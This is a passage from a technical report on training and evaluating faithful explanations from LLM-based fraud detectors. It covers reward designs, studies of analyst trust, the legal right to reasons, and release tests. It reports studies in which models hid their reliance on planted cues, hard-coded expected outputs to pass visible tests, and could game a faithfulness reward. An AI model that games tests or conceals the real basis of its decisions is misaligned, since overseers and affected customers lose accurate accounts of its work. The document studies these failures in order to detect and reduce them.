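Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether the reasoning is enough to reach an answer without the question. A program deletes the answer from the text, and a second model (GPT-4o-mini) follows the remaining steps to an answer, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't.

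Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks, rewarding only correct answers. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. By the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so the model's answer was practically fixed before it started reasoning. A Llama model trained on a number puzzle ended up writing only "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions.

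This is probably because the models didn't need the reasoning. On tasks with low CIR and SR, models that Yu and colleagues trained to answer directly were about 5 points more accurate on average than models that used reasoning. On tasks where either measure was high, reasoning raised accuracy by 18 points. Both measures rose reliably only where training had improved accuracy by more than 50 points.

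Supervised training beforehand helped a lot. For eight tasks where both measures had been close to 0, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote worked solutions, and the model learned to imitate the steps but not the final answers. Reinforcement learning then continued as before, with these approximate results:

| Worked solutions | Final CIR | Final SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
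| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 0.3 without worked solutions to between 0.5 and 0.63 with the larger sets. The solutions probably help because they teach a method that actually proceeds step by step. Explanations by fraud experts might not have the same effect, since a model can learn to write them while reaching its verdict by a shortcut.

Rewarding the measures directly worked without any worked solutions. The reward was 1 for a correct answer plus either the SR or the CIR of the output:

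$$r = r_{\text{out}} + \alpha\,\text{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = r_{\text{out}} + \beta\,\text{CIR}$$

With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set to 1, rewarding either measure raised it and generally raised the other too, while accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. To save time, the program cut the reasoning off at ten points instead of at every token.

A joint reward worked less well in another study. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) describes training Qwen3-14B with equal rewards for correct answers and for reasoning that other models could follow. Correctness stagnated, and the two rewards seemed to cancel each other out. The tasks and the faithfulness reward both differed from those of Yu and colleagues, so it is hard to say why only their combination worked.

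Both measures would have problems with fraud verdicts. Yu and colleagues favoured tasks with many possible answers, but a fraud verdict has only two. If a program deletes the word "fraudulent" from a list of red flags, anyone can still tell what the verdict was, so almost any one-sided explanation would get the top SR score. CIR averages over all the cutting points, so an explanation scores highest if it leaves the verdict open until the last few words, and a busy analyst doesn't want to read an explanation like that.

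### Routing the verdict through the text

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, leave the reward alone and change how the model learns from it. A fact in the prompt can influence the answer directly, or it can influence the written reasoning, which then influences the answer. They tried four ways of weakening the direct route during GRPO updates:

| Method | What changes during the update |
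|---|---|
| Update mask | The answer's tokens can't draw on the prompt, only on the reasoning |
| Gradient mask | The answer can still draw on the prompt, but training doesn't strengthen that connection |
| CoT Gradient | Only the positions of the reasoning tokens contribute to changes in the model's weights |
| FACT | The program disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt, and the model learns to cope |

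With all four methods, the model runs normally when it writes its outputs. The methods also need no judge or second model, which makes them attractive to developers who distrust graders.

The simplest experiment used arithmetic questions with a hint such as "A Stanford professor guessed 12". The hint was right 75% of the time, so a model could score about 75% by copying it. Under ordinary GRPO, a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model increasingly followed wrong hints but seldom mentioned the hinted number in its reasoning. All four methods made the model mention it much more often. Overall accuracy mostly levelled off near 75%, as before. CoT Gradient was clearly more accurate than the rest when the hint was wrong, so it seems to have reduced copying as well as exposing it.

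Mentioning the hinted number is weak evidence here, because correct working will contain that number whenever the hint is right. Jia and colleagues therefore changed the number in either the prompt or the reasoning, and compared how much each change affected the answer. Under ordinary training, the answer depended increasingly on the prompt rather than the reasoning. With the two masks and CoT Gradient, changing the reasoning had about as much effect as changing the prompt, or more.

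In a second experiment, Gemma models repaired faulty programs and were rewarded for passing tests they could see. They learned to cheat by writing down the expected outputs. With every training method, the 4-billion-parameter model passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. The models almost never revealed the trick in their reasoning under ordinary training or the gradient mask. They revealed it much more often under CoT Gradient, the update mask and FACT, but they kept cheating.

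The most encouraging result involves a cue that was absent from training. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary mathematics, then added wrong hints to the test questions. With CoT Gradient, the model was as accurate without hints as it was with ordinary training, and it followed wrong hints about as often. But when it followed one, its reasoning reflected the hint about 90% of the time by the looser of two measures. Under ordinary training, disclosure declined. They tried only CoT Gradient on this model because the masks require too much computation at that size.

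Their checks on their own measures also cast some doubt on CIR. On questions where a hint had changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 54.3%. Yet removing the reasoning altogether shifted Qwen's answers less than DeepSeek's, which would suggest that Qwen depended less on its reasoning. CIR is similarly based on how far the answer shifts when reasoning is missing, so it could also rank models wrongly.

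A bigger gap for a fraud model is that the explanation's tokens can still draw on the whole record, even though the masks block the path from the record to the verdict. The hosting company could lead the model to write "overall, this order is high risk" after citing only the email address. The verdict would then follow entirely from the text, with a high CIR and no direct shortcut, but the analyst still wouldn't learn that the hosting company played a part.

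### Matching the explanation's attributions to the verdict's

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, used feature attribution to choose between explanations. A model answered a multiple-choice question, and LIME estimated how much each word of the question had contributed to the answer. The model then wrote five explanations, and LIME estimated how much the same words had contributed to each explanation. An explanation scored well if the two rankings of words were similar, as measured by a rank correlation.

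Admoni and colleagues trained the model on pairs of the best and worst of the five explanations, using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected text. On commonsense questions, Llama-3.1-8B's average correlation rose from 0.182 to 0.206, and the correlation for its worst explanations rose from 0.050 to 0.079. Accuracy fell from 70.3% to 69.7%. Training it only to imitate the best explanations lowered the average correlation to 0.107, so including the worst explanations evidently helped.

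These gains are small. The correlation for the worst explanations rose by 57%, but only to 0.079, which is still close to no relationship. With Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 0.1083 to 0.1087, which is practically no improvement.

The gains carried over to other sets of questions, but mostly not to other attribution methods. A model trained with LIME scored better by LIME but hardly better by Layer Integrated Gradients, which measures how sensitive the output is to each word as the input changes from a blank to the real text. Admoni and colleagues describe the agreement between the two methods as moderate, but they report that both picked the same best explanation about 20% of the time, which is the rate expected by chance with five explanations to choose from. A developer who trains on the explanations that one method ranks highest may therefore be training for something the other method doesn't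 detect.

The score is also based on which input words led the model to write the explanation, not on what the explanation says. A fraud explanation could therefore depend heavily on the IP address and score well without ever mentioning it. For fraud detection, it would be better to extract the fields each explanation cites and compare them with the attributions for the verdict.

### Changing the verdict to fit the explanation

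Luo and colleagues propose a method that needs no training. The model answers and explains as usual. A second model then lists the facts in the question and deletes any that the explanation didn't include as a reason for the answer. The first model answers the shortened question in a fresh conversation, and the user sees only this new answer and its explanation. Facts that the first explanation didn't include as reasons can't influence the final answer, because they have been deleted.

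On questions with a planted hint, this raised the correlation between a fact's influence and how often explanations credited it from 0.274 to 0.873 for Qwen3.5-9B, and from 0.335 to 0.924 for Gemma-4-12B. This was an easy test because each prompt had only two parts to keep or delete, the question and the hint. The results were less clear on questions about people who differ in age, disability or another such trait. Gemma's correlation rose from 0.622 to 0.819, but Qwen3.5-9B's rose only from 0.780 to 0.786, and the uncertainty intervals overlapped for every model. Luo and colleagues found that the smaller Qwen model's explanations credited different facts each time it was given the same question, so each deletion removed some hidden influences but allowed new ones to appear.

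Telling the models to ignore any opinion the user had expressed did much less, and partly backfired. The share of hint-driven answers that acknowledged the hint fell from 22.5% to 1.9% for Qwen and from 12% to 0% for Gemma.

For the 84-dollar order, the method would delete the hosting company and keep the email address and failed payments. The model would probably then clear the order, since its fraud probability fell to 0.32 with a residential IP address. Deleting an unstated factor is desirable when that factor is a job applicant's gender. But a hosting company's address may be real evidence of fraud, and the method discards it because the explanation omitted it.

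The method could also harm honest customers. If an explanation lists only red flags, the method deletes everything in the customer's favour, such as a valid shipping address, and the model decides again from the red flags alone. A fraud team could avoid this by having the second model delete only those uncited facts that count against the customer.

### Rewarding the admission of a cue

With a planted cue, the developer knows exactly what the explanation ought to disclose. Suppose a colleague's note about a "bad feeling" changes 20 of 100 verdicts, and the explanation cites the note in 5 of those 20. Training might then have any of the following results:

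| | Verdicts changed by the note | Of these, explanation cites it | Disclosure rate | Unchanged verdicts that cite it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 5 | 25% | 0 |
| Model stops using the note | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Model uses it and says so | 20 | 19 | 95% | 0 |
| Model says so without using it | 1 | 1 | 100% | 79 |

If a developer ranked the results by disclosure rate alone, the 79 false admissions would come first and the model that ignores the note would come last. The developer also needs the other columns, and has to decide which result is right for the cue. The model should stop using a colleague's vague feeling, but it should use a hosting company's address and disclose that it did.

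Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compared training a model to acknowledge cues that influence its answers with training it to ignore them. They started with Llama 3.1 8B, which almost never acknowledged a cue. For questions where an unmentioned cue had changed the answer, Claude Sonnet 4 edited the reasoning to acknowledge the cue's influence, and the researchers trained Llama on the edited versions. They trained another copy of Llama to reason as though the cue were absent. They used only two kinds of cue to train both copies.

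Then came reinforcement learning with a deliberately flawed reward. In 90% of the questions a cue pointed to a wrong answer, and the model earned the reward by choosing it. The results for the five kinds of cue that were absent from the earlier training were:

| Earlier training | Admitted the cue, before → after | Hidden cue use, share of all answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% → 11% | 9% → 88% |
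| To ignore cues | 4% → 1% | 2.5% → 99% |
| To admit cues | 43% → 94% | 6% → 6% |

After reinforcement learning, all three models followed the cues more than 99% of the time. Training the model to ignore cues had looked best beforehand, but the reward made that model follow them again, and it no longer mentioned doing so. On questions without cues, the model trained to admit cues was 63% accurate, only slightly below the 65% for the model with no earlier training.

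Something similar could happen with fraud labels. If a bank marks every order with a certain delivery code as fraudulent, including legitimate ones, the verdict reward will teach the model to use the code, no matter how well the model had learned to ignore it. If the model has also been trained to disclose its reasons, its explanation might at least show the analyst that it used the code.

Another approach is to reward the disclosure directly. UnfaithRL, a collection of small research models, includes one trained this way, according to a model card hosted by FriendliAI. The reward favours answers that follow a misleading cue and name it as the reason. A related model, based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, was rewarded first for correct answers and then for following the cue, according to its FriendliAI card. The cards define a disclosure rate but give no results, and there appears to be no accompanying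 paper.

UnfaithRL's disclosure reward is useful for studying unfaithful reasoning, but a fraud team shouldn't copy it, because it favours using the cue over ignoring it. A safer version would give a bonus for naming a cue when an edit shows that the cue changed the verdict, an equal bonus for leaving out a cue that had no effect, and nothing otherwise. The verdict reward could then discourage reliance on useless cues, as long as the labels are sound.

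A model trained to disclose misleading cues may not learn to disclose useful evidence. Cornish and Rogers, in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested R1 on 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but reported fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Perhaps R1 mentions harmful hints because they conflict with its own reasoning, while helpful hints create no such conflict. Most of the evidence a good fraud model relies on is helpful, so a model trained on misleading notes might still not mention the hosting company.

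The admission also has to appear in the text the analyst reads. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, found that open reasoning models acknowledged hints about 87.5% of the time in their thinking text but only 28.6% of the time in their answer text. If the analyst sees only the final explanation, the reward should depend on that text alone.

### A reward built from edited orders

Nobody appears to have trained a fraud model with any of these methods, so they are untested on order records. The closest published method to a reward based on edited cases is counterfactual simulation training, by Peter Hase and Christopher Potts. Jia and colleagues describe it as rewarding the model when its reasoning helps a simulator predict how the model will respond to changed inputs. For fraud, one could skip the simulator and base the reward directly on the results of the edits.

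Suppose a program extracts the set of factors that an explanation cites, $C$, and treats the record's remaining factors as the uncited set, $U$. It makes one copy of the order in which all the cited factors have ordinary values, and another in which all the uncited factors do. If $\Delta$ is the resulting drop in the probability of the model's original verdict, a simple score is

$$q = \Delta(C) - \Delta(U) - 0.05\,|C|$$

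The score rises if the verdict depended on the cited factors and falls if it depended on the uncited ones. The last term subtracts 0.05 for each cited factor, so the model can't maximize its score by listing the whole record. The table applies the formula to the two orders from earlier, assuming that editing all three factors of the 84-dollar order leaves a fraud probability of 0.28 and that no other fields matter.

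| Order | Explanation cites | $\Delta(C)$ | $\Delta(U)$ | $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 dollars | Email address, failed payments | 0.04 | 0.59 | −0.65 |
| 84 dollars | Hosting company | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| 84 dollars | All three | 0.63 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 120 dollars | Email address, failed payments | 0.88 | 0 | 0.78 |
| 120 dollars | Email address | 0.03 | 0.04 | −0.06 |

Editing the factors in groups matters for the 120-dollar order because it has more than enough suspicious factors to be flagged, and editing them one at a time would have given a true explanation almost no credit. For an order the model clears, the edits would have to replace reassuring facts with less reassuring ones, because substituting ordinary values might change very little.

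The extra runs take a lot of compute. Running each edited copy five times adds ten runs per output. A group of eight outputs needs 80, and one pass through Lin and colleagues' 4,900 training orders needs 392,000, on top of the 39,200 outputs that GRPO already generates. The model would therefore write about eleven times as much text as usual. Outputs that cite the same factors can share their edited copies, so if a group's eight explanations cite only three sets of factors, the 80 runs fall to 30. A developer could also compute $q$ for only a fraction of the orders.

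The score $q$ can be added to the cautious reward proposed earlier as an extra term, $0.1q$. This term applies whether or not the verdict is right, because an honest customer whom the model wrongly flags needs the real reason at least as much as anyone else. At that weight, a correct verdict whose explanation cites at most ten factors still gets a higher reward than a wrong verdict, even if that explanation contains an invented fact and scores badly on $q$.

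GRPO would use this score mainly to change what the model writes. All eight outputs for an order come from the same model, so the edits measure the same dependence on the hosting company whichever explanation is being scored, and the outputs differ in $q$ only because they cite different factors. The verdicts could still change over many updates, perhaps towards flagging orders with one dominant factor that is easy to name, so the developer should keep comparing the share of orders the model flags.

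If none of the eight explanations mentions the hosting company, GRPO has no good example to reinforce. This could be common at first, since Llama almost never mentioned the cues. Before any reinforcement learning, the developer could run the edits on a few hundred orders, rewrite the explanations to name the factors that mattered, and train the model on the rewritten explanations. The rewriting has to follow the test results, because using an expert's opinion about which factors should have mattered would again teach the model to give plausible reasons rather than its real ones.

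### Keeping one test out of the reward

Before training, a high score on a faithfulness test is decent evidence that a model's explanations are faithful, since nothing has pushed the model towards a high score. Once the score is part of the reward, training reinforces anything that raises it. A model rewarded with $q$ might learn to write "unusual technical details", which the extraction program could count as citing the IP address, the device and the browser, but as only one factor. The model's score would rise while the analyst learned less. Rewards can also affect candour in less obvious ways. Chua and Evans (2025) give evidence in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that training with reward models makes responses less faithful.

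Yu and colleagues worried that a model rewarded for SR could exploit a similar loophole by repeating the question in its reasoning. The second model would then get the same answer with or without the original question. They therefore also measured a stricter version of SR, which deletes paraphrases of the question before the second model reads the text. The gains remained, which rules out that loophole, but the stricter measure shares most of SR's other weaknesses, including its tolerance of missing steps.

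Luo and colleagues' hint test is an extreme case because their method deletes any hint that the explanation doesn't acknowledge. Every remaining hint-driven answer therefore acknowledges its hint, and the disclosure score is 100% even if the explanations are useless. Evidence that the method works has to come from the other measures. On the hinted questions, the method made the models' answers to related questions more predictable. NSG rose from −8.3% to 21.1% for Qwen and from −19.0% to 12.5% for Gemma, though both uncertainty intervals reach down to 0.

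Two tests can also disagree when nobody has gamed either of them. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the planted-cue test wrongly counts incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. For some models, more than half of the reasoning that failed the cue test passed on other measures. A low score on the held-out test is therefore hard to interpret alone. Running that test both before and after training is more informative, because it shows whether the held-out score improves along with the score used in the reward.

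For a fraud model trained on $q$, simulatability on real pairs of similar orders would be a good held-out test because it uses no artificial edits and no program to extract cited factors. Another good test would be to plant a delivery code in the training data and check whether the explanations mention it, provided the edits used for the reward never change the code. If $q$ rises from 0.1 to 0.6 but the explanations become no more useful for predicting verdicts and don't mention the code, the model is probably exploiting a flaw in the reward.

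A held-out test also becomes less reliable with repeated use. A developer who saves ten versions of the model and keeps the one that scores best on the test has begun to select for that score, so the final check needs fresh orders and a different planted code.

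## Deciding what an explained flag may be used for

After training and testing its model, a fraud team still has to decide who should see the explanations, because an explanation that is good enough for an analyst can mislead a customer or an auditor.

### Pointing an analyst to evidence

An analyst reviewing a held order mostly needs true facts and somewhere to start, so the explanation has to be grounded. Faithfulness matters less here, because two failed payments are worth looking into even if they didn't affect the model's decision.

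This works only if the analyst treats the explanation as a list of leads. If the analyst assumes that the failed payments caused the flag, and the customer behind the 84-dollar order has an innocent story about them, the analyst may clear the order without looking into the hosting company. Showing the whole record beside the explanation is safer, because the analyst can then see what the explanation leaves out.

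Explanations might help analysts catch wrong flags, or they might just make the flags more convincing. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with difficult science and mathematics problems that most participants couldn't solve. Each participant judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Each condition had 25 participants.

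| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |

A one-sided argument made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided argument made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their figures show a smaller improvement with the reasoning summary too. Each figure for wrong answers comes from only about 100 judgements, so a gap of seven points could easily be chance.

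If the two-sided result holds up, it matters a lot for fraud, because about 72% of the flags from Lin and colleagues' largest model were false alarms. If analysts accepted wrong flags at the rates in the table, then out of 100 flags they would refuse about 42 honest customers with one-sided explanations and about 34 with two-sided ones. These numbers are only an illustration, because real analysts know far more about fraud than the participants knew about their problems, but they support keeping the rubric's criterion for contrary evidence.

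Other recent experiments have had mixed results on whether explanations help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on the AI's predictions without making their decisions more accurate on average. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. But in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answering questions from the American law-school admission test recovered from 47.5% of the AI's errors when they saw its explanations, compared with 27.5% when they saw only its answers. With explanations, they also agreed with more of its correct answers (89.2% compared with 62.5%).

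The difference may come from how much the reader can check. A law-school question contains everything needed to judge the argument. Similarly, in the fact-checking study *Show me the evidence* (2026), people followed wrong advice no more often when explanations quoted the evidence and connected it to the verdict than when they got no explanation. An order record falls in between, because an analyst can use it to confirm that two payments failed, but not whether a thief or a clumsy customer caused the failures.

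Some reviewers will barely read the explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports an initial assumption that participants would read every explanation in detail, which the data showed to be wrong. An analyst with a long queue has even more reason to skim than a study participant.

Replacing the human reviewer with a language model doesn't obviously help. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B on 60 simulated payments, half of them fraudulent, that were hard for an ordinary classifier to score. The language model could look up the transaction, the classifier's score and SHAP values, the accounts' connections, and similar past cases before giving a verdict with a written rationale. It judged 39 payments correctly, compared with 43 for a rule that flagged every payment the classifier scored at 0.5 or higher.

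The two methods disagreed on eight payments, and the language model was wrong on six of those. In all eight, it cleared a payment that the classifier would have flagged, on the grounds that the nearest legitimate example was closer than the nearest fraudulent one. It did this even when its rationale listed the classifier's score as the strongest evidence. Eight disagreements are too few to show that the language model is worse in general, but they show that a coherent rationale can accompany a bad decision. No human reviewers took part, so it is unknown whether analysts would have spotted the errors.

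None of these experiments tested fraud analysts reading a fraud model's explanations. A company can run that test by mixing past orders with known outcomes into the queue and showing the explanation for a random half of them. It should count how many wrong flags and how many correct flags the analysts overturn in each half. The test needs roughly 390 decisions on wrong flags in each half to detect a fall from 50% to 40% in the share of wrong flags that analysts accept, so a small pilot won't be enough.

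### Telling a customer why

A customer wants to know what caused the refusal and how to fix it. The explanation therefore has to be faithful to the decision, but even a faithful explanation may not tell the customer how to fix the problem.

Arunkumar V measured how often this happens when language models explain refusals under written rules. The rules covered software access and American food assistance, public housing and student aid. Computer programs made the decisions, so the researcher could calculate exactly which changes would reverse a refusal. Twenty models wrote 141,750 explanations. An explanation passed if changing the facts it cited could get the same request approved.

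Explanations that cited the cause of a refusal usually passed if there was only one cause. When there were several, citing a true reason predicted passing about as well as chance (AUROC 0.49). For 37% of the 17,859 explanations that gave at least one complete, correct reason, the person would still have been refused whatever they changed about the cited facts.

Models with 8 to 21 billion parameters passed 23% to 70% of the time on refusals with several causes. The leading commercial models passed 92% to 99% of the time, but their average fell to 84% when a refusal had four or more independent reasons. Asking for every reason raised the pass rate by 14 to 61 percentage points for the open models that had been below 90%. Asking three smaller models to tell the person exactly what to change didn't help. When a program followed their advice exactly, the request succeeded only 17% to 21% of the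 time.

A model explaining its own fraud verdict has the same problem, but these percentages don't apply to it because they come from models explaining somebody else's rules. If the shop tells the customer behind the 120-dollar order only about the failed payments, he may get a new card, order again and be flagged again for the new email address.

Mentioning both reasons would be more honest but not much more useful, because a customer can't change the age of an email address. Some benefit applicants also can't change the facts that count against them. In 86% of the combinations of facts that gave several reasons for refusing public housing, the facts an applicant couldn't reasonably change were enough for a refusal by themselves. This figure counts combinations, not real applicants. A fraud team should therefore offer another way to clear the order, such as confirming the purchase in the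 bank's app or speaking to a person.

A confirmation step also avoids teaching thieves to evade the model. If the shop tells honest customers to turn off a VPN, thieves can follow the same advice. Arunkumar V similarly warns that listing every reason for refusing access to software can help an attacker probe the rules. A thief with a stolen card number usually can't approve the purchase in the owner's banking app, so the shop can disclose the reason with less risk.

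### Auditing for error and bias

An auditor can use explanations to learn what the model relies on only if the explanations are faithful across many cases, including the ones the auditor is worried about. Suppose customers' names affect 100 of 1,000 flags, but the explanations mention this in only one of every 20 of those cases. The auditor will find about five mentions and may conclude that names hardly matter.

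Explanations are still useful for suggesting what to test. For example, the 14-billion-parameter model claimed that a five-year-old email address was a red flag, so an auditor could change the address's age and see whether the decision changes. To look for bias, the auditor should change the customer's name and check the decision again, instead of counting how often explanations mention names.

A model can also reach the same decision for two customers but give one of them a worse explanation. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) looked for this in 80 scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal risk. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in the person's demographic details, usually a name. The prompt stated the decision, and five models each had to justify it, which produced 400 pairs of explanations.

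The two explanations in a pair differed in length by 29.9 words on average (median 13.5). All eight of Veldanda's measures, which included tone, hedging and reading level, showed differences with extremely small p-values, but these are weak evidence that demographic group was the cause. Veldanda tested whether the absolute differences were greater than zero, and almost any two texts differ a little in length or tone. The study also did not compare two names from the same group.

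The direction of the differences is more informative. Explanations about women were 17.3 words longer on average than those about men. Explanations about Muslims contained 1.55 fewer distinct points than those about Christians, but that difference came from only eight scenarios repeated across five models. Explanations about racial minorities and white people differed by 2.2 words, which was not statistically significant. With 25 such comparisons, one or two would probably look significant by chance.

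Qwen3 32B had the largest gaps in explanation length, averaging 74.0 words, compared with 12.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. It sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one person and several paragraphs for the other. This might be partly because Veldanda limited each output to 512 tokens before deleting any hidden reasoning, so long reasoning could have left little room for the explanation.

Veldanda told two models to ignore personal characteristics, or to give everyone equally detailed explanations, but neither instruction significantly reduced the gaps in length or tone. A fraud team can repeat the experiment on its own records with a better control, by comparing swaps between groups with name swaps within the same group. People should also judge a sample of the explanations, since Veldanda used only automatic measures and a longer explanation isn't necessarily better.

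### What the law requires

In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender that refuses credit to tell the applicant the main reasons or that they have a right to receive them. *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary from the federal consumer finance regulator (the CFPB), comes close to requiring faithfulness. Plausible reasons aren't enough, because the reasons given must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a principal one. The lender must disclose the real reason even if the applicant does not see how it relates to creditworthiness.

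The commentary requires less in other ways. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable. It also doesn't have to give a fixed number of reasons, and according to the commentary, giving more than four is unlikely to help. Arunkumar V points out that a notice limited to four reasons can leave someone unable to reverse a refusal that had more than four independent causes. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, guidance from the trade association America's Credit Unions, quotes the regulation's rule that citing internal standards or a failed credit score is insufficient, so "Our fraud system declined you" would probably be insufficient too.

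If a lender combines a score with human review, the reasons for a refusal must come from whichever stage led to it. If the score was borderline and the reviewer then refused, the reasons must come from both stages, so a lender using a fraud score this way would need to know the model's real reasons as well as the reviewer's.

Regulation B covers applications refused because of suspected fraud, but generally not a declined purchase on an existing credit account. Its definition of adverse action excludes a refusal to authorise a transaction at the point of sale, unless the refusal amounts to closing the account, worsening its terms or denying a requested increase in credit. So the customer who placed the 84-dollar order normally has no right to reasons under this rule.

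The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies beyond credit. It gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile operator had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The credit agency told her that certain socio-demographic data had been "given equal weighting" and cited trade secrecy as its reason for withholding more.

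The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is what testing an edited copy of an order measures. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

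Whether this right covers a fraud flag depends on what the flag leads to. A flag that only puts an order in an analyst's queue is probably not a solely automated decision. A single refused purchase may not affect the customer enough to qualify, though closing an account might. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that in the earlier *SCHUFA* case the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it to accept or refuse a customer. By similar reasoning, the rule may still cover a fraud model if analysts approve nearly every flag.

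Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) gives people a separate right to explanation. A person can ask whoever used an AI system to explain its role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. This right applies to most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, if the decision significantly affects the person and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes credit scoring of individuals, with an express exception for systems that detect financial fraud.

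According to DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) define this exception narrowly. Fraud detection must be the system's main intended purpose, so a company that also uses the same score to set credit limits could lose the exception. The draft doesn't extend it to anti-money-laundering checks, though these often fall outside the credit-scoring category because they don't assess creditworthiness. Addleshaw Goddard reports that EU legislators agreed to postpone the main duties for standalone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

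Secrecy rules can limit what a company tells the customer. American banks must report certain suspicious transactions to the authorities, generally those of 5,000 dollars or more, and may not disclose a report or anything that would reveal its existence. The underlying facts of the transaction are not secret merely because they appear in a report. EU law similarly forbids banks and other covered firms from telling a customer that they have made such a report or may be investigating money laundering. An explanation to a customer should never mention a report, and the safest way to ensure this is to keep any field about reports out of the record the model reads.

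| Rule | Order refused as suspected fraud | Consumer's credit application refused |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B (US) | Generally no | Yes, including when fraud was the suspicion |
| GDPR right to information (EU) | If the decision is solely automated and the effect is significant | Under the same conditions |
| AI Act's right to explanation (EU) | Usually no, because of the fraud exception | If a high-risk credit system contributed and the Act's other conditions are met |
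| Secrecy of suspicious-activity reports | If the firm has reporting duties | If the firm has reporting duties |

### Releasing a model

A team should set separate pass marks for verdicts, groundedness and faithfulness, because an average would let good verdicts hide false explanations. Suitable marks depend on what mistakes cost, but a first version could look like this:

| Property | Test | Pass mark | If the model fails |
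|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | Recent orders with known outcomes, at the natural rate of fraud | Flags no more honest orders and catches no fewer frauds than the current system | Keep the current system |
| Groundedness | 300 explanations of wrong flags, checked against the record | No false statements | Show analysts the record without the explanation |
| Faithfulness | 200 flagged orders, with cited and uncited factors edited separately | In 90% of orders, only the cited factors were enough for the flag | Use explanations only as leads for analysts |

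The groundedness sample consists of wrong flags because honest customers will dispute those. If all 300 explanations pass, the true error rate is probably below 1%, since the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval after $n$ clean results is about $3/n$. A team should also check a separate sample of correct flags, because analysts will read explanations for both kinds.

Even a 90% pass rate for faithfulness is too low for a letter to a particular customer, because the explanation for that customer's order might be among the 10% that fail. The team should run the edits on that order before sending reasons. Five runs each of the original and two edited copies take only 15 runs. If the explanation fails, the team can use further edits to find the factors that mattered and write the letter from those results. It may be simpler to write every letter this way and never send customers the model's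 own explanation.

The team should repeat all three tests after each retraining and any change to the prompt or the decision threshold. Lin and colleagues' largest model became much better at finding fraud while its explanations became far less accurate, so the other tests are needed even when verdicts improve. Part of the sample should stay the same so that versions can be compared, and part should be new so that nobody tunes the model to the test. With 200 independently drawn orders each time, a fall in faithfulness from 90% to 80% would be nearly three standard errors, which is large enough to notice.

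The wording on the screen should match what the team has tested:

| Situation | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| Analyst, explanation not tested on this order | "Facts that may be worth checking: email address first seen 3 days ago, two failed payments today." |
| Analyst, order tested | "With a residential IP address, the fraud score falls from 0.91 to 0.32." |
| Customer, order tested | "We declined this order mainly because it came through a hosting company's network. You can confirm it in your bank's app." |

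The untested version avoids "because", "due to" and "the model flagged this order for". A heading like "Facts worth checking" won't help much if the text below it still presents those facts as the cause, and models trained to justify their verdicts will often write that way. Instead, the model can fill in a list of facts for and against fraud, and a fixed template can supply the sentences around them.
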